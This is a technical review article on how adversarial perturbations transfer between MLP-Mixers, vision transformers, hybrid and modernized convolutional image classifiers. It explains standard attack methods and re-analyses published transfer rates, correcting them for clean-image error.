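# Adversarial transfer between MLP-Mixers, convolution-attention hybrids and modernized convolutional networks

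## The architectures, and how transfer between them is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For an image classifier, the alteration is a faint pattern of noise added to an image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) explained in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that such inputs often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can fool a model without knowing its parameters. The attacker computes the noise on a model whose weights are available, adds it to the image, and submits the result to the target model.

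How often this works depends on the two models. For years both were nearly always convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the image. From 2020 onwards, other designs reached similar accuracy. The Vision Transformer (ViT) relies on attention, an operation that weighs every part of the image against every other. The MLP-Mixer replaces attention with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of matrix multiplications with a nonlinearity in between. Hybrids use both convolution and attention. Modernized convolutional networks are CNNs rebuilt with design choices from the transformer era, and ConvNeXt is the standard example. Because these networks differ in several ways at once, it is still an open question which difference best predicts whether a perturbation made on one will fool another.

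### Making a perturbation and moving it

Let f be a classifier, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximize L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The constraint is that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, which equal 8 and 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

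Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so attackers climb the loss in small steps. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount α. Clip then limits each value to within ε of the original and keeps it in the legal range of 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same steps from a random starting point within ε of the original. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods gave similar transfer results, with PGD slightly weaker in most cases.

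The attacker uses gradients from the source model, also called the surrogate or substitute, to make an adversarial image. The attacker then tries that image on the target model, or victim, without access to its weights. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source that the target misclassifies. These attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, and any wrong label counts as a success. A universal perturbation, by contrast, is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

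For the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used I-FGSM to craft adversarial images on ResNet-50, a standard CNN, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of these images, the older CNN VGG-16 36.5%, the windowed transformer Swin 15.7%, and ViT 7.5%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the rates for VGG-16, Swin and ViT to 57.9%, 28.1% and 14.5%. Because changing the attack can almost double the transfer rate between the same two networks, rates from different studies are comparable only where the attack and the budget match.

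### One block from each of four networks

The Vision Transformer (ViT) begins by cutting the image into non-overlapping square patches and embedding each with one linear layer, a step called patchification. A 224 × 224-pixel image with 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the linear layer maps to a vector called a token. More generally, a token is the vector for one patch or one spatial position anywhere inside a network. The first layer or layers, which turn pixels into features, are called the stem, and ViT's is a patchifying stem.

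Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, add a learned position code to every token, prepend an extra token for classification, and pass the sequence through identical blocks. In each block, self-attention moves information between tokens, then a two-layer MLP processes each token separately. Both steps normalize their input and add their output to the unnormalized input through a skip connection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that this design assumes little about images. Every CNN layer builds in locality and a two-dimensional neighbourhood, whereas ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

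**MLP-Mixer.** Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, kept the patches and the two-part block and took out attention. The tokens form a table X with one row per position and one column per feature, or channel. In the base model with 16-pixel patches (Mixer-B/16), X has 196 rows and 768 columns. A Mixer layer computes

U = X + W₂ σ( W₁ LN(X) )

Y = U + σ( LN(U) W₃ᵀ ) W₄ᵀ

where LN is layer normalization and σ is GELU, a smooth nonlinearity applied to each number separately. In the upper equation the weight matrices multiply from the left, so they combine rows, that is, positions. W₁ has size 384 × 196 and W₂ has size 196 × 384, and all 768 channels share them. In the lower equation the matrices multiply from the right and combine channels within one position. W₃ is 3072 × 768, W₄ is 768 × 3072, and all 196 positions share them.

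Token mixing combines positions, and channel mixing combines the features at one position. Excluding biases, each layer of this model has about 150,000 token-mixing weights and about 4.7 million channel-mixing weights, so only about 3% of a layer's weights move information across the image. Mixer needs no positional encoding because W₁ has a separate column for each position, which already makes the output depend on token order.

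**ResNet.** The main block of ResNet-50 has three convolutions: a 1 × 1 that reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3, and a 1 × 1 that restores the number. Each has its own batch normalization, and a skip connection runs around all three. The 3 × 3 convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in one operation, so ResNet doesn't cleanly separate token mixing from channel mixing. Its stem is a 7 × 7 convolution with stride 2 and overlapping windows, followed by max pooling. The network is also hierarchical, since its grid of positions shrinks over four stages while the number of channels grows, whereas ViT and Mixer keep the same grid throughout.

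In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by altering a ResNet step by step until it resembled a Swin transformer in everything except attention. The stem cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches, and four stages of blocks follow. Each block starts with a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and so mixes information only across positions. After layer normalization, a 1 × 1 convolution widens the features fourfold, GELU is applied, and another 1 × 1 convolution narrows them again. The two 1 × 1 convolutions, with GELU between them, are equivalent to a transformer's channel-mixing MLP.

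Layer normalization rescales each token using that token's mean and standard deviation, so its effect changes with the input. In a trained model, batch normalization uses statistics gathered during training, so it applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel.

### Token mixing as one matrix

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, proposed a common description of these blocks. A block normalizes its input, applies some token mixer, adds the result to the input, and then does the same with a channel MLP. What varies is the mixer, and for the networks at issue it has roughly the form

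Y = AX,

where X holds the normalized tokens and A is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j says how much position j contributes to position i. The designs differ in where A comes from.

Attention computes A from the input, so A differs from image to image. Each token yields a query and a key, and the entry A_ij is the match between the query at i and the key at j after a softmax. Attention also applies a linear map to the channels, so it mixes channels as well as tokens.

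In the Mixer family, A is learned and then fixed. The form is exact for ResMLP, a close relative of Mixer, because ResMLP uses a single linear layer across positions where Mixer uses two (*Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, 2021). Mixer has a GELU between W₁ and W₂, so the product W₂W₁ is only a linear approximation of the layer.

Depthwise convolution also has learned, fixed weights, but its matrix A is local, and each entry depends only on the offset between i and j. A 7 × 7 kernel has 49 free parameters per channel, compared with 38,416 for a full matrix over 196 positions. Each channel has its own matrix, whereas all channels in Mixer share one. Tolstikhin's group observed that Mixer can be seen as a very special CNN that uses 1 × 1 convolutions for channel mixing and, for token mixing, a depthwise convolution as large as the image, with one kernel shared across all channels.

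In PoolFormer, which Yu's group built to test their description, A is a pooling operation with no learned parameters. It averages each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and subtracts the token itself, since the skip connection adds it back.

These distinctions matter because the attack uses derivatives. If the input changes by a small dX, the output of a linear mixer changes by A·dX. Attention adds a further term, dA·X, because the perturbation also changes the mixing weights. A perturbation made on a ViT can therefore exploit changes in the mixing weights, which do not depend on the input in a ResMLP or a ConvNeXt. Whether this makes the perturbation transfer worse has to be tested experimentally.

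The form also explains why some stems and mixers are used together. With 4-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 3,136 positions, so a full A would have nearly ten million entries. Yu and colleagues note that attention and spatial MLPs can usually process only hundreds of tokens. Networks with a fine stem therefore tend to mix locally, and those with global mixing tend to have a coarse stem. The table shows where the main designs fit.

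| Network | Token mixing | Stem | Hierarchy | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | 16 × 16 patches | None | Layer |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Two-layer MLP across all positions | 16 × 16 patches | None | Layer |
| ResMLP-S24 | One linear layer across all positions | 16 × 16 patches | None | Learned scale and shift only |
| gMLP-S | Linear layer across positions, used as a multiplicative gate | 16 × 16 patches | None | Layer |
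| ConvMixer-1536/20 | 9 × 9 depthwise convolution | 7 × 7 patches | None | Batch |
| PoolFormer | 3 × 3 average pooling | 7 × 7 convolution, stride 4, overlapping | Four stages | Layer, over positions and channels together |
| Swin-T | Attention within 7 × 7 windows | 4 × 4 patches | Four stages | Layer |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 × 7 depthwise convolution | 4 × 4 patches | Four stages | Layer |
| ResNet-50 | 3 × 3 convolution that also mixes channels | 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2, then max pooling | Four stages | Batch |
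| ViT on ResNet features (hybrid) | Convolution, then global attention | ResNet stem | Stages, then constant | Layer in the transformer part |
| BoTNet (hybrid) | Convolution, with attention in the last stage | Convolutional | Four stages | Batch |
| HaloNet, hybrid version | Local attention, with convolution in some layers | Convolutional | Four stages | Batch |
| Visformer-S (hybrid) | Convolution in the first stage, attention later | 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | Three stages | Batch |

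"Hybrid" evidently covers quite different designs. One of these networks puts a whole ResNet in front of a transformer, while another replaces a few layers deep inside a ResNet and leaves the stem unchanged.

### Three ways of counting

Studies of transfer report percentages that look alike and measure different things.

The simplest practice is to count the target's errors on all the adversarial images. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, did this on an ImageNet-compatible set from a 2017 competition. (ImageNet is the standard collection, with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.) The trouble is that every classifier gets some clean images wrong, and this count credits those errors to the attack. If r is the error under attack and e the error on the clean images, a corrected rate is

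(r − e) / (1 − e).

The numerator removes the images that the target already got wrong, and the denominator counts only those it got right. The formula is exact only if every image the target got wrong before the attack stays wrong after it. If the noise corrects some of them, the true rate is a little higher than the formula gives.

Correcting for clean error can change a conclusion. In the data from Benz and colleagues, ViT-L/16 misclassified 13.6% of the adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, but it also misclassified 10.7% of the clean images, so the corrected rate is 3.2%. ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the examples made on ViT-L/16 and 7.0% of the clean images, which gives a corrected rate of 25.7%. Transfer from the transformer to the CNN is a bit more than twice as common as the reverse in the raw figures, and about eight times as common after correction.

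Other studies avoid the problem by counting errors only on images that every model classifies correctly without noise. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, apply this rule to each pair of models separately. The rule removes clean errors entirely, but it also changes which images are tested. The more models a study includes, the fewer images qualify, and those that do are the easy ones. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer rates between the same two models can differ vastly depending on the choice of test images, because each example transfers or fails on its own.

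Some studies report remaining accuracy, the share of adversarial images that the target still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Li and colleagues prefer it because they can add a new target without choosing the images again, which a proper success rate would require. However, they started from 5,000 images that all their targets classified correctly, and on such a set the transfer rate is 100% minus the remaining accuracy. On an unselected set, the same subtraction gives the uncorrected error.

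| Study | Attack and budget | Images | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | I-FGSM, 7 steps, 16/255 | 2017 competition set | Error on all images |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten steps, 16/255, various attacks | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images | Error on all adversarial examples |
| Li and colleagues | 100 steps, 8/255, various attacks | 5,000 that all targets classify correctly | Remaining accuracy |
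| Hwang and colleagues | PGD, 50 steps, 8/255 | From a sample of 5,000, those that both models classify correctly | Error, averaged over both directions |

In the 2026 benchmark, the adversarially trained target, a network whose training included adversarial examples, misclassified between 39.7% and 40.6% of images under plain one-step, iterative and momentum attacks, while VGG-16's error rate ranged from 36.5% to 57.9% under the same three. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the target would probably have misclassified most of that 40% without any attack.

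Transfer also depends on how the target model preprocesses the image. A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops its input, which disturbs an adversarial pattern tuned to exact pixels. With a ResNet-50 source and I-FGSM at 8/255, Li's group measured an average remaining accuracy of 86.16% without the targets' own preprocessing and 87.79% with it. That difference is only 1.63 percentage points, but it represents more than a tenth of the successful transfers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that resizing alone can cut transfer significantly. Hwang's group resize the attacked image whenever the two models take different input sizes, so this loss affects only some of their model pairs.

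### Why A to B differs from B to A

Gaps like the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 also occur among CNNs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reported that adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a reason from the loss itself. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss of target B rises by roughly δ · g_B. The attacker, who has only A, points δ along g_A. If the budget limits the overall length of δ to ε, the rise is

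ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For the attack from B to A the rise is ε · ‖g_A‖ · cos θ. The angle is the same both ways, but the length belongs to whichever model is the target. Two models can therefore agree perfectly about which direction is harmful and still transfer unequally, because one of them reacts more strongly to a push of a given size. Under the per-pixel budget of I-FGSM the attacker uses signs instead of the gradient itself. Each pixel's agreement then counts in proportion to the target's own gradient, so not even the alignment term is exactly symmetric.

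Transfer also depends on a property of the source alone, which is how much its loss surface would change if it were retrained on fresh data from the same distribution. If the surface would change a lot, a perturbation that raises the source's loss may rely on quirks of its particular training set, and so may not transfer. Demontis's group measure this property as the variance of the loss over training sets, and find that simpler, smoother models are better sources. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reached a compatible result for deep networks, finding that large models were worse sources than small ones of good accuracy and that local roughness of the loss surface reduced transfer.

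The experiments behind this account are old and small. Demontis and colleagues used handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) trained pairs of LeNets, a very small CNN, from identical starting weights and found that transfer was much more symmetric when the two gradients had similar size. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes across different kinds of learner, which a comparison of a Mixer with a ConvNeXt would require. The derivation still implies that a study has to report transfer in both directions. Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), a score from Hwang's group, is the logarithm of the transfer rate averaged over both directions, so it measures how similar two models are but doesn't show which is the better source.

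### Three candidate predictors and why they travel together

Three properties of a model could plausibly predict transfer: its token mixing, its patch embedding and its training recipe. Token mixing determines which parts of the image influence one another, and hence how the gradient spreads. The patch embedding, or stem, is the last layer the gradient passes through on its way back to the pixels, so its filters and grid shape every perturbation. The training recipe consists of the data, pretraining, augmentation, regularization, optimizer and training length, and it can have a large effect even when the architecture is fixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models lowered target accuracy more than those made on ordinarily trained models, both within and across the CNN and ViT families.

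Released models can rarely be used to separate these effects, because a new architecture usually comes with a new stem and a new training recipe. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the clean accuracy of CNNs and transformers. They retrained an unmodified ResNet-50 with a recipe close to Swin's, using 300 passes over the data instead of 90, the AdamW optimizer, and heavy augmentation such as Mixup and CutMix. This alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Anyone comparing the original ResNet-50 with a Swin would have attributed that gain to attention.

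The models compared in transfer studies can differ in training as well as architecture. The main ViTs in the comparison by Benz's group were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of 14 million images, while the Mixers and plain ResNets were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The group acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to rule out all other factors when using public models. Wang and colleagues point out that the widely used torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust versions trained under stronger augmentation, so "ResNet-50" in two papers may refer to different models. Hwang and colleagues include only models with between 79% and 83% accuracy on ImageNet and exclude those trained with extra data or distillation, which reduces the differences in training but does not eliminate them.

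Experiments designed to isolate one part of an architecture can also change other parts. PoolFormer was meant to show how little the token mixer matters, and it beat DeiT-B, a ViT trained with a modern recipe, by 0.3 points of accuracy. But PoolFormer also differs from DeiT-B in its four stages, overlapping stem and normalization.

In the table, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T have the same stem, number of stages and normalization, and nearly the same training recipe. They differ mainly in token mixing. If perturbations transfer easily between them, token mixing is a poor predictor of transfer, but any of the shared properties could be the reason. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T both mix tokens by convolution but differ in almost everything else, so poor transfer between them would have at least three possible explanations. Choosing among these explanations requires training two networks that differ in only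 one respect.

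## MLP-Mixers as sources and as targets

Like a ViT, an MLP-Mixer divides the image into patches, keeps the patch grid the same size throughout the network and applies an MLP across channels. It differs mainly in how it mixes tokens. If transfer depends mostly on token mixing, perturbations should transfer poorly between a ViT and a Mixer. If the shared parts matter more, perturbations should transfer more easily between these two models than between either one and a ResNet.

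### Transfer among ViTs, Mixers and ResNets

Benz and colleagues tested this in 2021 on eight models: the base (B) and large (L) versions of ViT and Mixer, ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, and a second version of each ResNet pretrained on far more data. They ran I-FGSM on each model for seven steps with a budget of 16/255, then tested the resulting images on all the others. The table covers the main pairs. Each cell gives the published rate r, followed by the rate corrected for clean error e, (r − e)/(1 − e).

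| Source | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: Mixer-B/16 | Target: Mixer-L/16 | Target: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 48.8 / 40.6 | 50.5 / 38.1 | 31.7 / 26.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 / 27.1 | – | 89.1 / 86.4 | 32.0 / 26.9 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 27.7 / 20.3 | 80.3 / 77.1 | – | 28.4 / 23.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 18.2 / 9.8 | 28.9 / 17.5 | 35.6 / 19.5 | 81.6 / 80.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 / 9.3 | 28.4 / 16.9 | 34.5 / 18.1 | – |
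| No attack (clean error) | 9.3 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 7.0 |

The published rates include clean errors. Benz and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target's prediction differs from the true class, and they describe no step that removes images the target already misclassifies. Consistent with this, no published rate is lower than the target's clean error.

ResNet-50 as a source shows how much this matters. Mixer-L misclassified 34.5% of its adversarial images and Mixer-B 28.4%, so the larger Mixer looks easier to fool by 6.1 points. But Mixer-L also gets 20.0% of the clean images wrong, compared with 13.8% for Mixer-B. The corrected rates are

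Mixer-L: (34.5 − 20.0) / (100 − 20.0) = 18.1%

Mixer-B: (28.4 − 13.8) / (100 − 13.8) = 16.9%.

The remaining gap of 1.2 points is too small to mean much on a set of 1,000 images.

The correction also removes an exception that the group reported in its white-box tests, where the attacker has the target's own gradients. The Mixers and ViTs generally resisted these attacks better than the ResNets, but at a tiny perturbation budget of 0.1/255, Mixer-L seemed weaker than ResNet-50, with an error rate of 41.1% against 35.8%. After the correction, Mixer-L has the lower error rate, 26.4% against 31.0%.

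The correction widens other gaps. The published transfer rates are nearly symmetric, at 28.4% from ResNet-50 to Mixer-B and 32.0% in the reverse direction. The corrected rates are 16.9% and 26.9%, so Mixer-B is clearly the better source.

Transfer is highest within a family, as expected of networks that differ mainly in size: before correction, ViT-L fooled ViT-B on 90.9% of images, and Mixer-B fooled Mixer-L on 89.1%. Comparing sources from outside the Mixer family is more informative. After correction, ViT-B fooled Mixer-B on 40.6% of images and ResNet-50 fooled it on 16.9%. *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, an earlier workshop version of the same study by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, included two more ResNets, and none of the six convolutional networks fooled Mixer-B on more than 28.9% of images before correction. So a Mixer is much more vulnerable to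 attacks from a ViT, which shares its patches and channel MLP, than to attacks from a convolutional network, even though the ViT mixes tokens by attention and the Mixer does not.

Adversarial examples from Mixer-B and ViT-B transferred to ResNets at almost the same rates. The published rates were 40.8% for Mixer-B and 40.9% for ViT-B on ResNet-18, 32.0% and 31.7% on ResNet-50, and within 1.4 points of each other on the two ResNets with extra pretraining. Replacing attention with an MLP had no visible effect here, but this ViT also had much more pretraining data than the Mixer, so the effects of the two differences could have cancelled out. The level of these rates is also uncertain. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (2022) reports that plain PGD from Mixer-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 only 1.5% of the time, and clean errors cannot account for a difference that large.

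Adversarial examples made on ViT-B fooled Mixer-B 40.6% of the time, while those made on Mixer-B fooled ViT-B 27.1% of the time. Demontis's group would predict this if Mixer-B is more sensitive to perturbations of a given size, but the evidence on that is mixed. Benz and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to search for the smallest perturbation, measured by overall length, that changes each model's answer. The average was 0.468 for ViT-B, 0.375 for Mixer-B and 0.371 for ResNet-50. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final label, gave the same order on 100 images, with lengths of 3.98, 1.97 and 1.74. By these two measures, ViT-B is the hardest of the three to fool. However, attacks with a fixed perturbation budget fooled ViT-B more often than Mixer-B. PGD at 0.5/255 succeeded on 86.5% of images for ViT-B and 82.0% for Mixer-B, and Bandits, which queries the model repeatedly,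 succeeded on 91% and 41% of 100 images. ViT-B's general resistance to attack may explain part of the poor transfer to it, but these tests do not settle the question.

### The frequency test

Benz and colleagues also tested which frequencies in an image each network relies on. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The group applied low-pass filters, which keep the low frequencies, and high-pass filters, which keep the high ones, to clean images at a range of cut-offs. They then measured each network's accuracy on the filtered images.

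When the filter removed high frequencies, the ResNets lost accuracy faster than the ViTs and Mixers, though the Mixers lost accuracy faster than the ViTs at intermediate cut-offs. When it removed low frequencies, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. The group concluded from the two tests that Mixers behave more like CNNs than like ViTs.

The transfer table shows that ViTs are much better sources than ResNets against a Mixer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if perturbations transferred because networks rely on the same frequencies. The frequency test can help explain only why ResNet-50 fools Mixer-B more often than it fools ViT-B (16.9% against 9.3%). A ResNet's perturbation probably consists largely of fine texture, which does more harm to a network that uses fine texture.

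A more recent experiment supports this limited role for frequency. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, measured gradients and found 1.75 times as much energy in high frequencies as in low ones for ResNet-50, but only 0.88 times as much for ViT-B/16. They then changed a momentum attack on ResNet-50 to track the two frequency bands separately, which keeps the high frequencies from dominating the low ones. On 1,024 images, this raised the error of ViT-B/16 by 4.0 points, that of Mixer-B/16 by 1.3 and that of ResNet-101 by 0.1. The Mixer again falls between the other two, but its increase amounts to about 13 images, so frequency explains little of the difference between a good source and a bad one.

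In another of their 2021 tests, Benz and colleagues attacked each model with PGD at a very small budget and recorded its accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The per-class accuracies were relatively similar for ViTs and Mixers, and the two plain ResNets resembled each other. This grouping matches the transfer table better than the filter test's does, perhaps because it also depends on how the networks respond to an attack, whereas the filter test uses only clean images.

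### Transformer-made perturbations on MLP models

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, looked at the same direction of transfer with a new attack. It exploits a known weakness of attention. Attention outputs weighted averages of tokens, so the tokens in a deep transformer tend to grow more alike from block to block. Let z be the table of token features at some layer and z₀ their average. The diversity of the tokens is

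r(z) = ‖z − 1z₀ᵀ‖,

where 1 is a column of ones, so r measures how far the tokens lie from their common mean. The attack takes small sign steps that reduce r in the middle layers of the source model. It needs no correct label, because it tries to make the tokens indistinguishable instead of pushing the output towards a particular mistake.

Gao and colleagues generated perturbations on several transformers, using 30 steps and a budget of 16/255, and tested them on two ResNets and two MLP models. They measured the share of 1,000 images whose predicted label changed. With ViT-L/16 as the source and momentum added to the new attack, the rates were 76.2% on ResMLP-24, 68.3% on Mixer-B/16, 40.0% on ResNet-50 and 33.1% on ResNet-101. They attribute the higher rates on the MLP models to the feed-forward layers (the channel-mixing MLPs) that those models share with transformers.

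Their own results for an ordinary attack make that explanation doubtful. When they used the standard momentum attack on CaiT-S, a deeper variant of ViT, the rates were 43.3% on ResMLP-24, 34.8% on ResNet-50, 28.2% on Mixer-B and 20.1% on ResNet-101. Mixer-B and ResMLP both contain transformer-style feed-forward layers, yet they are 15 points apart with a ResNet between them. Shared feed-forward layers should also help perturbations travel from a Mixer to a ViT, but in the 2021 table Mixer-B fooled ViT-B no more often than it fooled ResNet-50. (If the ViT is harder to fool in general, that could be hiding some benefit.)

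The papers that introduced ResMLP, CaiT and DeiT have the same first author, Hugo Touvron, and the three models share much of their training recipe. That could explain why adversarial examples crafted on transformers transfer so well to ResMLP and less well to Mixer-B, which a different group trained.

With ViT-L/16 as the source, a Nesterov version of the momentum attack, which looks one step ahead before computing the gradient, changed Mixer-B's answer on 36.2% of images and ResNet-50's on 34.7%. The new diversity attack with momentum raised Mixer-B's rate to 68.3% but ResNet-50's only to 40.0%. This attack makes patch tokens alike, which evidently does far more damage to a network built on them. But these models combine feed-forward layers, 16-pixel patches and a constant grid, and the experiment does not show which of them is responsible. A ConvNeXt would have been a useful target because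 it has the same kind of feed-forward layer without the coarse patches or the constant grid.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer, much stronger attacks on a Mixer and a ResMLP. It used the same 2017 competition set as Benz's group, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Its error rates are calculated over all adversarial images, including those whose clean versions the model already misclassified. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the seven attacks.

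| Source | Target: MLP-Mixer | Target: ResMLP | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.7–62.3 | 31.1–68.7 | 17.2–48.7 | 97.9–99.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1–96.7 | 96.3–99.5 | – | 75.6–88.2 |
| Swin-T | 67.2–93.2 | 69.3–97.6 | Not reported | 60.7–91.7 |

The main finding from 2021 still holds up that transformers are far better sources than ResNets for attacks on MLP models. The weakest attack on ViT-B/16 fooled the Mixer 89.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the strongest attack on ResNet-50. The Mixer's errors on clean images cannot explain the gap, because both attacks target the same model.

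Transfer rates have risen since 2021. Benz's group measured 48.8% from ViT-B/16 to Mixer-B, and none of the newer attacks falls below 89%. The 2021 rates are therefore weak evidence of how safe a Mixer is today, and are useful mainly for comparing one pair of models with another.

Which of the two MLP models is fooled more often depends on the attack. With ResNet-50 as the source, the weakest attack fooled the Mixer more often than ResMLP (41.7% to 31.1%), but the strongest fooled ResMLP more often (68.7% to 62.3%). A higher error rate on clean images in the Mixer could cause such a reversal, because those errors add the most to the fooling rate when the attack is weak and almost nothing when it succeeds on nearly every image.

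Although Swin-T and ViT-B/16 both use attention, ViT-B/16 was the more effective source against the Mixer under all seven attacks. ViT-B/16 was also more effective against the Mixer than against ResNet-101 under every attack, usually by about ten points. For Swin-T, the difference between those two targets was mostly smaller and in one case reversed. Swin differs from a Mixer more than ViT-B/16 does in several respects, including its windowed attention, finer patches and shrinking grid.

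Wang, Gao and Xu provide a second recent comparison, with ResNet-50 as the source and Mixer-B/16 among the targets. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The rates for three of the attacks in their test were:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 29.3 | 37.2 | 45.7 |
| Variance tuning (averages gradients from nearby images) | 48.4 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
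| Diverse inputs (randomly resizes and pads the image) | 53.4 | 58.2 | 69.9 |

The images are selected only so that the source classifies them correctly, so a target's errors on clean images still count as successful attacks. Mixer-B has the lowest clean accuracy of the three targets, which could explain much of why it is fooled slightly more often than ViT-B under variance tuning. Its lower accuracy cannot explain why Swin-T is easier to fool than Mixer-B, since correcting for clean errors would widen that gap.

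Mixer-B falls between ViT-B/16 and Swin-T in how easily a ResNet's perturbations fool it, and it did so under seven of the eight standard attacks in the study. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T use attention and Mixer-B does not, so whether a target uses attention is a poor guide to how easily it will be fooled. Patch size would be a better guide in this small set, since the two networks with 16-pixel patches are harder to fool, but three networks are too few to establish that.

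Neither of these newer studies includes gMLP, the gated relative of Mixer, or uses an MLP model to generate perturbations. The evidence on plain attacks with Mixers as sources still comes from the 2021 and 2022 measurements, which conflict with each other.

### The universal-perturbation result

One result from Benz and colleagues does not fit any of these measurements. They made a universal perturbation (one pattern for all images) on each of their eight models, with a budget of 10/255. Every pattern worked on the Mixers. Those made on ViTs and ResNets produced error rates of 95.3% to 95.7% on Mixer-B and 95.6% to 96.0% on Mixer-L. The same patterns were much less effective on other networks. For example, the ResNet-50 pattern gave an error rate of 12.2% on ViT-B/16, 2.9 points above that model's clean error.

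This is very hard to reconcile with the I-FGSM table, where attacks from the ResNets used a larger budget and tailored the noise to each image but never pushed either Mixer above 35.6%. The group called the Mixers extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations and wrote that it had no clear explanation.

The weakness could be real. A universal pattern has to overpower any image it is added to, so it tends to be a strong, regular texture, unlike noise fitted to one image. A Mixer's token-mixing weights are fixed for each position, so it always applies the same weights to the pattern, whereas a ViT recomputes its mixing weights for every image. That might make a Mixer easier to attack with a pattern designed for it, but it does not explain why a pattern designed for ResNet-18 works almost as well on Mixer-B as one designed for Mixer-B itself (95.7% against 98.6%).

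Two sets of results count against a general sensitivity to patterned noise as the explanation. Benz and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and other common corruptions. Mixer-B classified 47.0% correctly and ResNet-50 39.2%, although their accuracy on clean images is nearly equal. In the 2024 experiments by Gao and colleagues, one of the comparison attacks, SAGA, transferred badly from a DeiT to almost every other model, so its perturbations were close to untargeted noise for those models. These perturbations changed ResNet-50's answer on 24.3% of images and Mixer-B's on only 12%.

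The closest later test uses generators, which are networks that an attacker trains once to produce a perturbation for any image. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) observed that such generators often draw nearly the same pattern on every image, which makes them almost universal. They tried four earlier generators, all trained against VGG-16, with a budget of 10/255, the same as in the universal test. These changed the predictions of 16 convolutional networks on 59.2% to 71.5% of images on average, but those of an MLP-Mixer on only 24.6% to 31.7%.

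The other possibility is a fault in the evaluation. Every network expects its input pixels on a particular scale, and a serious scaling mistake would make a Mixer fail on almost any image, perturbed or not. The results look like that kind of failure, because the error rate on Mixer-B barely depends on which pattern the attacker adds. Six patterns from very different networks gave error rates within 0.4 percentage points of one another, while on ResNet-50 the patterns from the other ViTs and ResNets gave error rates from 31.7% to 63.3%.

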